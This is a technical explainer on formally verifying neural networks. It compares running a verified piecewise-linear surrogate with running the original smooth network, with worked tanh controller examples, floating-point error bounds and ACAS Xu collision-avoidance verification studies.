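# Running the verified piecewise-linear network instead of the smooth network it approximates

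## Why a piecewise-linear network is verified, and why one might run it

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove, by computer, that a trained network's output stays within stated limits for every input in some region. Verification programs work best on piecewise-linear networks, which are built from straight-line pieces, but many trained networks use smooth curves. An engineer with a smooth network can replace each curve with a chain of line segments, prove the property for that approximation, and then decide which of the two networks to install. The advantage of installing the approximation is that the proof then applies to the network in use. However, the approximation behaves differently from the original network, and the proof is about a mathematical function rather than the program that the device runs.

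### Networks, activation functions and properties

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as sensor readings or pixel values, into another, such as control commands or a score for each class of image. It does so in layers. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and passes every resulting number through an activation function; the last layer usually omits that final step. With one hidden layer the whole network is

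N(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where σ is the activation function and training has set the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. Without σ the layers would collapse into a single linear formula.

The best-known piecewise-linear activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Another is hard tanh, which equals z between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. Smooth activation functions include tanh and sigmoid, which are S-shaped curves built from the exponential function, and GELU, which resembles a rounded ReLU and equals z times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

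Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes a property of a network as a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs that must follow. For example, if every pixel of an image lies within 0.1 of a given photograph of a cat, the score for "cat" must exceed the score for "dog". A safety property over an input region X has the same form, requiring that a particular output not exceed a limit L for every x in X. The cat example fits this form if the output is the dog score minus the cat score, which must stay below 0. An input in X that violates the requirement is a counterexample. Testing can find counterexamples, but no finite number of tests can prove that none exist.

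### Why straight pieces allow an exact answer

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small network that computes the larger of two numbers with three ReLU units:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

Suppose both inputs range from 0 to 1 and the output must not exceed 1. Each ReLU is either off (output 0) or on (output equal to input), so three units allow at most eight combinations. Because x₂ is never negative, the second unit stays on and the third stays off, so only the first needs to be split into two cases. The output is x₁ when x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ otherwise. Checking each case means finding the maximum of a linear function over a flat-sided region. This is a linear program, which standard algorithms can solve exactly. Neither maximum exceeds 1, so the property holds. If the limit were 0.9 instead, the first case would give the counterexample x₁ = 1,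 x₂ = 0.

Larger networks differ only in the number of cases. Once a solver has chosen a phase for every unit, the remaining problem is a linear program, as Ehlers explained in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). There are finitely many choices, so the search must end. This makes a complete verifier possible. Given enough time and exact arithmetic, such a program either proves a property for every input in a region or returns an input that violates it.

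"Enough time" can be very long, because fifty ReLU units allow 2⁵⁰ combinations of phases, about a thousand trillion. Ehlers's solver avoids checking most of them by choosing phases a few at a time. If a partial choice already contradicts the constraints, the solver discards every way of completing it. Bounds on the inputs also show that many units never change phase within the region, like two of the three units above. Even so, verifying piecewise-linear networks is NP-complete, which means a counterexample is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly on every network.

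Splitting tanh into intervals does not simplify verification in the same way, because tanh is still curved on every interval. Deciding whether the output can exceed L then requires reasoning about equations that contain exponentials. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) considered networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. They proved that a procedure for settling every such verification question exists if and only if there is a procedure for deciding every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. The logician Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether the second procedure exists. *Verisig* (2018) had already noted that a positive answer would follow from Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory. Bollig's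 notes list Tarski's problem as open, and *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still describes a positive answer as a conjecture. The equivalence does not cover GELU, because its formula also contains the Gaussian integral.

Properties of smooth networks can also be proved, but there is no guarantee of an exact answer in every case. This theoretical difference mostly disappears if one accepts a small error tolerance in the computed maximum. Isac and colleagues point out that finding the range of a network's outputs is then NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) gives the same classification for a robust variant of verification that covers tanh, sigmoid and GELU. The theoretical advantage of piecewise-linear networks therefore matters most when the worst output lies very close to the limit. Their practical advantage applies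 more widely, because so many solvers already handle linear cases.

### The transfer gap

Call the trained network with smooth activations f, the original, and the piecewise-linear network that approximates it g, the surrogate. Suppose that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ e for every x in X, and that a complete verifier has proved g(x) ≤ c there. Then

f(x) ≤ g(x) + e ≤ c + e

and these two facts support no stronger bound on f. The difference between surrogate and original is the transfer gap. It can make a property that holds for one false for the other.

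A proof about g carries over to f whenever the slack, L − c, is at least e, where L is the limit set by the property and c is the worst output found by the verifier. If the limit is 1, the worst output is 0.97 and e is 0.05, the bound on f is 1.02, so f may or may not respect the limit. Counterexamples may also fail to carry over. An input at which g reaches 1.03 breaks the limit for g but perhaps not for f, and g would have to exceed 1.05 to guarantee that f breaks it too. When the property compares two scores, each score can differ by e between g and f, so the margin between the scores must be at least 2e.

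The bound e must hold over the whole region, and the largest difference on a test set is only a lower estimate of it. Computing a sound bound requires tracking the error through the network, because later weights can magnify or shrink a small discrepancy at one unit before it reaches the output.

### Three ways to proceed

One can run the smooth network f and allow for the approximation error e. In *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) replace each activation with line segments plus a bounded error, and they bound the error of the whole network by a weighted sum of the errors at its units. They then distribute a fixed number of segments where they reduce that sum most. They include the error terms in the verification problem, so the resulting output range is valid for f. More segments make e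 smaller but give the solver more cases to search. For tanh and sigmoid the extra search is modest, since they report that up to five pieces approximate either curve well.

One can also verify f directly, by enclosing each curve instead of replacing it. Albarghouthi's simplest version uses boxes. The sigmoid rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as its input goes from 0 to 1, so the verifier allows any output in that range for any of those inputs. A proof then holds for f, but a violation may rely on a value that the sigmoid never takes at that input, so finding one doesn't show that f fails. Most tools use sloping lines above and below the curve instead, with the same limitation. In *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026), for example, a computed violation of zero or less proves the property, and any other result is inconclusive. Several segments per curve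 would enclose it more tightly, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, warn that the number of constraints then grows exponentially from layer to layer. The step-shaped envelopes of *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) converge on the true bounds as the steps shrink, so the method is complete only in the limit. Direct verification is still a serious alternative for smooth controllers of modest size.

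Or one can run g, and then e drops out of the proof.

### The argument for running the surrogate

Set out in steps, the case for the third choice is this:

1. A complete verifier has proved the property for g on the whole region X.
2. Carrying the proof over to f requires a sound bound e no larger than the slack, and a direct attempt on f may end without an answer.
3. g is good enough at the task.
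4. The program that runs on the device computes g, with an error no larger than the slack.
5. Therefore, running g yields a device that does its job and provably respects the limit, and nobody needs to know e.

A verifier and some analysis can settle the first two premises for a given network. The third and fourth depend on the application and the equipment, and can be tested only in particular cases.

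If someone has already shown that e is smaller than the slack, the proof for g also covers f, and there is no safety reason to prefer g. Premise 2 therefore limits the argument to cases where e is too large or nobody has managed to bound it.

Premise 3 is independent of the proof. For example, a network that outputs 0 for every input respects any positive limit but is useless. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the original's outputs or decisions, while accuracy is how well a network performs the task itself. A surrogate can differ from the original and be just as accurate, or even correct some of its mistakes. Once g is the network in use, the proof holds regardless of fidelity. Fidelity still matters because engineers may have tested f for months, and the less g resembles f, the less evidence those tests provide about g.

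### From the surrogate to the device

Premise 4 is not trivial, because the device executes the final result of a chain of conversions rather than the mathematical function g itself, and each conversion can alter the outputs.

| Step | What can change |
|---|---|
| Original to surrogate | Line segments replace the smooth curves, and engineers may retrain the weights. This is the transfer gap. |
| Surrogate to exported file | The export tool may round the weights, merge neighboring layers or rewrite operations. |
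| Exported file to compiled program | The compiler chooses the order of additions. It may combine a multiplication and an addition into one rounded step, or lower the precision. |
| Compiled program to device | The processor and its libraries determine the rounding and the treatment of very small numbers. Parallel hardware may add in a different order from one run to the next. |

Running g removes the first row from the safety argument. Using a verifier that reads the exported file rather than the training code removes most of the second row too, because the verifier then analyzes the weights that the compiler will receive. The last two rows remain. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore treat the theoretical and deployed networks as different mathematical objects and argue that a proof about one is not generally a proof about the other.

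Most of the remaining trouble comes from floating point, the finite number format most networks use. The usual 32-bit version keeps 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it can represent only every second whole number, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. As a result, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, while the reordered sum 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues show that 64-bit arithmetic computes the first version correctly but fails in the same way at 2⁵³. Ordinary networks seldom contain numbers this far apart, but each layer consists of long sums, and every addition can round. A file that lists the weights and operations does not specify the order of those additions, so two faithful implementations of the same file can return different outputs.

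The execution gap is the difference between a network's output as defined over real numbers and the output of the program that runs on the device. It uses up slack exactly as the transfer gap does. If the program's output stays within r of g(x), the proved bound for the device is c + r. A device that runs f has the bound c + e + r′, where r′ is that program's rounding error. In small networks with ordinary weights, r is usually far smaller than e, but it is not zero, and a complete verifier will certify a property even if it has no slack.

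The surrogate also makes r easier to bound. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that a computer evaluates ReLU and hard tanh without rounding, since it only has to compare numbers and select one. Sigmoid and tanh need an approximate routine, which adds error and may differ between software libraries. With g, rounding therefore happens only in the weighted sums. Someone must still bound r or establish by other means that the program on the target device reproduces the trained model, exactly or within a stated error. Engineers call that task replication, and premise 4 depends on how strong the evidence for it is.

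## A small tanh controller, calculated both ways

In this invented example, a controller f reads six sensor values, each between −1 and 1, and outputs a motor command that must not exceed 1. It has one hidden layer of 64 tanh units, whose weights and constants are at most 1 in magnitude. Each output weight is 1/16 or −1/16, so their absolute values sum to 4, and the output constant is at most 1 in magnitude. An engineer who wants to prove that the command never exceeds 1 builds a surrogate g by replacing every tanh with line segments and keeping all the weights.

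### Replacing tanh with line segments

The piecewise-linear approximation joins neighboring knots, which are points on the tanh curve at regular intervals h from −3 to 3, with straight lines. Beyond ±3, it stays constant at ±tanh 3, or about ±0.9951. With h = 0.5 it has 12 segments and two flat tails, 14 pieces in all. With h = 0.25 it has 26 pieces.

To see how far a segment can stray from the curve, let p be the line that meets tanh at a and a + h, and pick any z between them. Choose a number K so that the expression

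tanh(s) − p(s) − K(s − a)(s − a − h)

equals zero at s = z. It also equals zero at both ends of the segment. A smooth function with three zeros has a second derivative of zero somewhere among them, and the second derivative of a straight line is zero everywhere, so at some point tanh″ = 2K. The error at z is therefore half of tanh″ at that point times (z − a)(z − a − h). That product is largest in size at the midpoint, where it reaches h²/4. Hence

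|tanh(z) − p(z)| ≤ (h²/8) × max |tanh″|

The second derivative of tanh z is −2t(1 − t²), where t = tanh z. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) places its extremes at t = ±1/√3, where its magnitude is 4/(3√3), or about 0.770. The error bound is then 0.0241 for h = 0.5 and 0.0060 for h = 0.25. On the tails, the magnitude of tanh is between 0.9951 and 1, so the error there is below 0.005, within both bounds. The bound for the coarse version (h = 0.5) is close to its largest actual error, which is 0.0233, near z = 0.75.

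Halving h doubles the number of segments and divides the error by four. Uneven spacing needs fewer segments for the same error, because tanh is nearly straight over much of its range. The algorithm in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* lengthens each segment until its error reaches a set tolerance, then starts the next. This rule, applied outward from 0 with a tolerance of 0.0241, puts knots near 0.61, 1.13 and 1.90 and reaches 3 with a fourth segment. The approximation then has ten pieces, compared with 14 for even spacing at the same tolerance. *Adaptive quadratures for nonlinear approximation of low-dimensional PDEs using smooth neural networks* (2023) notes that any approximation of tanh over the whole line needs at least three pieces, because the curve levels off at two different heights. Hard tanh has three, and its largest error is 1 −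 tanh 1, or 0.238.

The surrogate is an ordinary ReLU network. Schwartz and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of ReLUs can reproduce any continuous chain of segments. Here the formula is

ψ(z) = −0.9951 + Σ cⱼ ReLU(z − zⱼ)

where the zⱼ are the knots and cⱼ is the change of slope at each one. In the coarse version the slope is the same on both sides of 0, so that knot drops out and 12 ReLUs replace each tanh. The hidden layer grows from 64 tanh units to 768 ReLUs. The extra cases are fewer than that number suggests. The 12 ReLUs switch on one after another as z rises, so only 13 of their 4,096 on-off combinations can occur.

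### Carrying the proof back to tanh

Both networks feed the same numbers into their activation functions, so each hidden unit of the coarse surrogate differs from its tanh counterpart by at most 0.0241. The absolute values of the output weights sum to 4, so the outputs of f and g differ by at most 4 × 0.0241, or about 0.096.

Suppose a complete verifier finds that the largest output of the coarse surrogate is 0.95, which leaves a slack of 0.05. The error of 0.096 exceeds this slack, so the proof does not transfer to f. It shows only that the output of f stays below 1.046. Now suppose the largest output of the fine surrogate is also 0.95. Its error is at most 4 × 0.0060 = 0.024, which is less than the slack. The output of f therefore cannot exceed 0.974, and the tanh network provably respects the limit.

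The coarse result does not reveal whether f is safe. Take an even smaller network with a single unit,

f(x) = 4 tanh(x) − 1.4974

for x between 0 and 0.75. Both f and its coarse surrogate increase with x, so each is largest at 0.75. There the surrogate outputs 0.950 while f outputs 1.043 and breaks the limit. The fine surrogate has a knot at 0.75, where it agrees with tanh exactly, so the verifier would have reported the violation. An engineer who knows only that the coarse maximum is 0.95 could be dealing with either kind of network.

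The engineer doesn't need to find out which case applies if the controller runs the coarse surrogate itself. Apart from rounding, the surrogate's command never exceeds 0.95, even in the second case, where the tanh network would have sent 1.043.

A second hidden layer makes the transfer harder. In the analysis by Schwartz and colleagues, the error that reaches a unit is the previous layer's error multiplied by the absolute values of the incoming weights. The unit multiplies that by its steepest slope, at most 1 for tanh, and adds its own approximation error. If the weights into each second-layer unit sum to 3 in absolute value, the fine surrogate's error grows from 0.0060 to 0.024 at those units and to 0.096 at the output, which exceeds the slack. A spacing of 0.175 between −3.5 and 3.5 would reduce the output error to 0.047 but require 42 pieces per unit. Schwartz and colleagues point out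 that the calculation may overstate the error because it assumes the steepest slope everywhere and ignores errors that cancel when weights have opposite signs.

Verifying f directly, by enclosing each curve, needs no separate error term. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) draws one chain of segments above a curve and another below it. It shifts both chains slightly outward so that rounding errors in the construction cannot push either chain across the curve. The two chains give a range of values, but a motor needs a single command, so this construction is useful only to someone who intends to run f.

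### The slack needed for rounding

When g runs, the program's rounding error still uses up some slack. In 32-bit floating point, each operation has a relative error of at most δ = 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Jeannerod and Rump's *Improved error bounds for inner products in floating-point arithmetic* (2013) proves that the error in a sum of n products is at most nδ times the sum of the products' absolute values, provided no number is too large or too small for the format. The bound holds for any order of addition, so the engineer doesn't have to know which order the compiler chose.

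Assume that the verifier read the same 32-bit weights that the program uses. The calculation for the coarse surrogate then has four steps:

1. Each hidden unit adds six products and a constant. Counted as seven products, none larger than 1, they give an error of at most 7 × 7δ, or 49δ.
2. The segments are never steeper than 0.924, so they do not enlarge this error. Evaluating them adds some. Each activation is a sum of 13 terms whose absolute values total less than 14, which gives at most 182δ. The subtractions z − zⱼ add up to 13δ more. Every hidden output is now within 244δ of its exact value.
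3. The output weights multiply these errors by at most 4 in total, which gives 976δ.
4. The output layer adds 65 terms whose absolute values total at most 5, for another 325δ.

The total is 1,301δ, or about 0.00008, which is roughly 1,200 times smaller than the coarse surrogate's transfer error of 0.096. The engineer would need about 800 evenly spaced segments for every tanh to make the transfer error equally small.

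The tanh program also rounds. Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, tested the 32-bit tanh of 13 software libraries on every possible input. The largest error in each library was between 0.5 and 2.59 units in the last binary digit, and for results below 1 that unit is at most δ. With the least accurate library, the same four steps give about 533δ for f, or 0.00003.

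This is less than the bound for the surrogate, because a good tanh routine introduces less rounding error than a sum of 13 terms. A program could instead pick the right segment by comparison and evaluate only that line, which would cut the activation's own error to about 2δ. But the program would perform different operations from the ReLU network that the verifier checked, so someone would have to show that the two agree.

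The table assumes a verified maximum of 0.95 in every row.

| Network that runs | Surrogate used in the proof | Slack needed for transfer | Slack needed for rounding | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | Hard tanh, 3 pieces | 0.954 | 0.00003 | 1.904 |
| tanh | Coarse, 14 pieces | 0.096 | 0.00003 | 1.046 |
| tanh | Fine, 26 pieces | 0.024 | 0.00003 | 0.974 |
| Coarse surrogate | Itself | 0 | 0.00008 | 0.95008 |

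These rounding figures are worst cases, and Jeannerod and Rump say that their bound usually overestimates the error by a wide margin. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) found that errors in transformers, the type of network behind language models, were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than worst-case bounds. Depth, however, increases the error. In *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025) show that later layers multiply the relative error made in earlier ones, by a large factor where big positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Typical activation functions such as tanh and ReLU do not increase the relative error.

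With a verified maximum of 0.95, rounding is harmless. If the verifier had returned 0.99995, the slack would be 0.00005 and the guarantee for the program would be 1.00003, so the proof would no longer cover the device. An actual violation can occur when there is no slack at all. Suppose that at the worst input the output layer adds the four numbers

1, 3 × 2⁻²⁵, −3 × 2⁻²⁶, −3 × 2⁻²⁶

Their exact sum is 1, so a complete verifier correctly certifies the limit. But 32-bit numbers just above 1 are 2⁻²³ apart. Adding from left to right, the program rounds the first sum up to 1 + 2⁻²³. Each of the last two numbers is less than half that spacing, so subtracting it changes nothing after rounding. The program outputs about 1.00000012.

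An excess this small would not noticeably affect a motor, though it could matter where a property compares two nearly equal scores. If the network's output stays far enough below 1, the engineer can use the verifier to prove a limit of 0.9999 instead, which leaves more margin than the rounding bound requires. Running the program in 64-bit arithmetic would reduce the bound to about 10⁻¹³.

### A stable controller becomes unstable

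The limit on the command is only one of the things an engineer wants from a controller. Suppose x measures how far a machine has drifted from its target position, and each time step changes the drift to

x⁺ = 1.95x − u(x)

Without the control u, each step would multiply the drift by 1.95. Let u be the smallest possible tanh network, u(x) = tanh x. The slope of tanh near 0 is 1, so each step multiplies a small drift by 1.95 − 1, or 0.95, and the machine returns to its target. It does so from any starting point within about 0.40 of the target. Farther out, tanh x is too small to reduce the drift.

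If the coarse surrogate replaces tanh, the segments on either side of 0 have slope tanh(0.5)/0.5, or 0.924. Each step then multiplies a small drift by 1.95 − 0.924, or 1.026, so the drift grows. A drift of 0.01 passes 0.5 after 154 steps, and above 0.5 the control is even weaker relative to the drift. The machine never settles unless it starts exactly on target. Yet the surrogate never differs from tanh by more than 0.0241, and a verifier would correctly prove that the surrogate's command stays between −1 and 1.

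| Control u | Largest difference from tanh | Slope at 0 | Factor per step near 0 | Starting points that return to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | Within 0.40 |
| Fine surrogate | 0.0060 | 0.980 | 0.970 | Within 0.34 |
| Coarse surrogate | 0.0241 | 0.924 | 1.026 | Only 0 itself |
| Hard tanh | 0.238 | 1 | 0.95 | Within 1.05 |

Hard tanh, the crudest approximation, gives the best controller here. It has the same slope as tanh at 0 and corrects more strongly farther out, so it recovers from larger drifts than tanh does. The fine surrogate is stable but slower, taking 23 steps to halve a small drift, compared with 14 for tanh. The largest output error determined whether the proof of the limit could transfer, but it does not predict these differences in recovery.

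In *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, Fabiani and Goulart (2021) study a linear system in which a ReLU network replaces a model predictive controller, which solves an optimization problem at every step. They prove that the system converges to a neighborhood of the target if the network's largest approximation error is below a certain threshold. To guarantee convergence to the target itself, they also require the error to have a small Lipschitz constant near the target, meaning that the error changes slowly as the state changes.

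In the example, the error's slope near 0 must stay below 0.05, because the tanh loop multiplies drifts by 0.95 and a factor above 1 is unstable. The fine surrogate's error has a slope of 0.020 there, which is within the limit, and the coarse one's has 0.076, which is not. The coarse surrogate also fails the first condition, because the tanh loop can tolerate a constant error of up to 0.0075 and the surrogate is off by as much as 0.014 within the range where tanh works. Fabiani and Goulart stress that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails them may still behave well. Adding segments reduces the slope error more slowly than the output error. In general, the slope error shrinks in proportion to h and the output error in proportion to h².

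The engineer can also check stability directly on the surrogate, since it is piecewise linear too. The verifier can test whether each step reduces every drift up to 0.25 by at least 2%. The fine surrogate passes because each step multiplies such drifts by a constant factor of about 0.970. The coarse surrogate fails, and the verifier returns a counterexample such as x = 0.1, which grows to 0.1026 in one step. Anyone who runs g also has to check it for every other property that mattered in f.

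## Aircraft collision avoidance: ReLU networks in place of decision tables

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has become a standard test case for neural network verification. The system chooses turns by looking up the situation in a very large table, and engineers proposed a set of small ReLU networks as a compact replacement. They trained these networks directly on the table's entries, so there was no smooth network to approximate. The transfer gap is therefore between the table and the networks.

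### The table and the 45 networks

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, by seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. A decision table covers the combinations of these quantities with a grid of 120 million points. For each point, the table holds a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system rounds its measurements to the nearest grid point and issues the advisory with the best score.

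The 600 million scores take up more than 2 GB, even after engineers thinned a larger table by a factor of 180. Modern computers can easily hold that much, but certifying new avionics hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimate that a version under 120 MB would suit existing equipment.

Julian and colleagues first replaced the table with a single large ReLU network of 2.4 MB. Its preferred advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of the grid points, whereas decision trees of up to 100 MB differed at more than 6%. The best two scores are often close together, so a small error can change which advisory is preferred. When they trained the network with the usual squared error, it matched the table in only 72 to 74% of the states where the table advised a turn. They then penalized underestimates of the best score and overestimates of the others more heavily, which raised the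 agreement to 90 to 94%.

The large network took 50 times as long as a table lookup. To recover the speed, the developers trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the vertical time and five previous advisories. Only one network runs for each state. The versions that verification researchers use have six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units each, and all 45 together take up less than 3 MB.

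Simulated encounters measure how well a system avoids collisions, which is accuracy rather than fidelity. The main measure is the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft at the same altitude pass within 500 feet of each other. Over 10 million encounters, it was 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table, 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ with the first set of small networks, and 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the final set. If every encounter counted equally, the final set had about 1,451 near collisions and the table had 1,472. That difference is too small to establish that the networks are safer, but it does suggest that a network can depart from the table without getting worse at avoiding collisions.

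### What Reluplex proved

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver of the same name and applied it to the 45 networks. The solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It uses separate variables for each ReLU's input and output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input. It keeps repairing values that violate a bound or a ReLU, and splits a unit into on and off cases only after repairing it five times. After the solver had split about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

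Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Property 3 covers an intruder directly ahead and flying toward the aircraft. It requires the network to score some turn as better than clear of conflict. Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks to which it applies, in just under eight hours in total. Property 1 limits the clear-of-conflict score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. It also timed out on property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large.

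The solver found counterexamples to two properties. Property 2 requires that the clear-of-conflict advisory never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and slower, and 35 networks violated it. The team judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory. Property 8 allows only clear of conflict or another weak left turn in certain encounters that follow a weak left turn. The counterexample to this property was an input at which the network's output differed from the table's, and the team planned to retrain the network.

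Reluplex is a complete verifier in theory, but its implementation used 64-bit floating point for speed, so even its proofs are subject to rounding error. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and rebuilt the solver's equations when it grew too large. They say this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee that the results are sound.

Each property also concerns a single run of a single network, so proving it can do little to establish safety in flight. In the region property 3 covers, the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet ahead, and the aircraft fly almost straight at each other at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. They meet in less than a second, during which a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet. If both are at the same altitude, no turn can prevent a near mid-air collision. Safety depends on the advisories issued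 many seconds earlier, which property 3 does not cover.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined complete encounters, in which the networks issue an advisory every second and the aircraft follows it. They assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that turns exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

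Bak and Tran's method starts from every possible near collision and works backward, one second at a time, to check whether an encounter could have led there. To keep the number of cases finite, they round the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to a network. They can then run the network on each rounded state instead of reasoning about its layers. The search found collisions within about a minute. When they replayed these encounters with the unmodified networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the advisories turned it back. They analyzed the networks but not the table, so their result does not show whether the compression introduced the fault.

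For part of the operating range, speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they did prove that the networks with rounded inputs never cause a near collision under the same assumptions. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It applies only to a system that rounds its inputs, so an engineer who wants to rely on it has to install the rounding step along with the networks.

Rounding the inputs also weakens the case for piecewise-linear networks. Since the method only runs the network, it would work equally well with tanh or GELU. As Bak and Tran observe, a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. Rounding makes the controller somewhat coarser, and the number of cases grows rapidly as inputs are added, so the approach suits systems with only a few inputs.

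### Agreement with the table, point by point

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) directly compared the outputs of five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory, with the table's advisories. The five networks matched the table in 92 to 99% of states where the table's advisory was no maneuver, but in only 57 to 70% of states where it was a turn.

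An average over all states would largely hide this. If 90% of states needed no maneuver, a network that matched the table in 98% of those states and 60% of the others would still match it in 94% of all states.

The low figures may overstate what the compression lost. Boniol and colleagues used five tables of nearly 90 million states each, about 449 million in all, whereas Julian and colleagues compressed a table of 120 million, so the networks may have learned from a different version. Julian and colleagues also trained their later networks on scores that left out one of the penalties for clear of conflict, then added that penalty back after the network had run. A comparison that omitted that step would count extra disagreements. Still, the figures are far below the 90 to 94% that the large network achieved on turns, and anyone wanting to install the small networks would have to explain the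 difference.

This is consistent with the Reluplex proofs. Property 3 covers a small fraction of the possible encounters and accepts any of the four turns there. A network could output a left turn wherever the table gives a right turn and still satisfy the property. The proof therefore establishes a definite fact about the network but almost nothing about how closely it matches the table.

Boniol and colleagues also checked the properties on the tables themselves. The results for properties 3 to 10 can be set beside those from Reluplex:

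| Property | Networks | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: some turn | Proved for 42 | Holds |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: some turn | Proved for 42 | Holds |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | Proved for the one tested | Fails after a weak or strong right turn |
| 6. Intruder far away: clear of conflict | Proved for the one tested | Holds |
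| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | No answer for the one tested | Fails after a weak left or weak right turn |
| 8. After weak left, large vertical separation: clear of conflict or weak left | Counterexample in the one tested | Holds |
| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | Proved for the one tested | Holds |
| 10. Intruder far away, different speeds and network: clear of conflict | Proved for the one tested | Holds |

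Boniol and colleagues conclude that several properties proved on networks are false for the tables, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The table violates property 5 only after a right turn, while Reluplex tested a network for the case in which the previous advisory was clear of conflict. Boniol and colleagues also report failures of properties 1 and 2, but those properties concern scores, and their method stores only the final advisory, so they cannot have tested the properties as originally worded. Property 8 is the clear case of a transfer gap, since it holds for the table and fails for the network trained to replace it.

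Fidelity to a table can be measured by counting the entries the network reproduces, but the maximum difference between two networks has to be proved. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, combine the two networks into a larger one that outputs the difference between them. A bound on that output is the error e from the earlier sections. If both are ReLU networks, the combined network is also piecewise linear, so a complete verifier can find e exactly. Xiang and Shao use the method to replace ACAS Xu networks with smaller ones that are quicker to verify.

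### Safety nets: storing the exceptions

An engineer can correct the disagreements between the network and the original table with a safety net, a small table that holds the original's answer wherever the network is wrong or has not been proved right. For each input, the program checks the safety net first. If it finds an entry, it returns the stored advisory. Otherwise it runs the network. A less accurate network needs a larger safety net, but the combined system can be just as correct.

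*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how Damour, de Grancey and colleagues applied the idea to ACAS Xu in 2021. They fixed the aircraft speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and set the time until loss of vertical separation to zero. They then divided the ranges of the three remaining quantities into 304,000 boxes along the table's grid lines. For each box, a verifier checked that every advisory the network could produce there was consistent with the table. A fast approximate method handled most boxes, and they ran Reluplex and Ehlers's solver on the rest. Any box without a proof went into the safety net.

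The two best network designs agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. If those rates count boxes, about 13,000 to 14,000 boxes needed stored entries. The entries took up only 162 kB and 39 kB. A proof for a box covers every input inside it, including those between grid points, so this version uses the ReLU network's piecewise linearity. Like any such proof, it assumes exact arithmetic.

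Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) replaced the boxes with an exhaustive check of individual points. They used HCAS, which issues turn advisories, and VCAS, which issues climb and descent advisories. Both are simplified, open-source relatives of the full system. HCAS has 40 networks and 2.15 million grid points, and VCAS has nine networks and 36.5 million. They ran the networks at every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever the output was wrong.

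| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories, one byte per point | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

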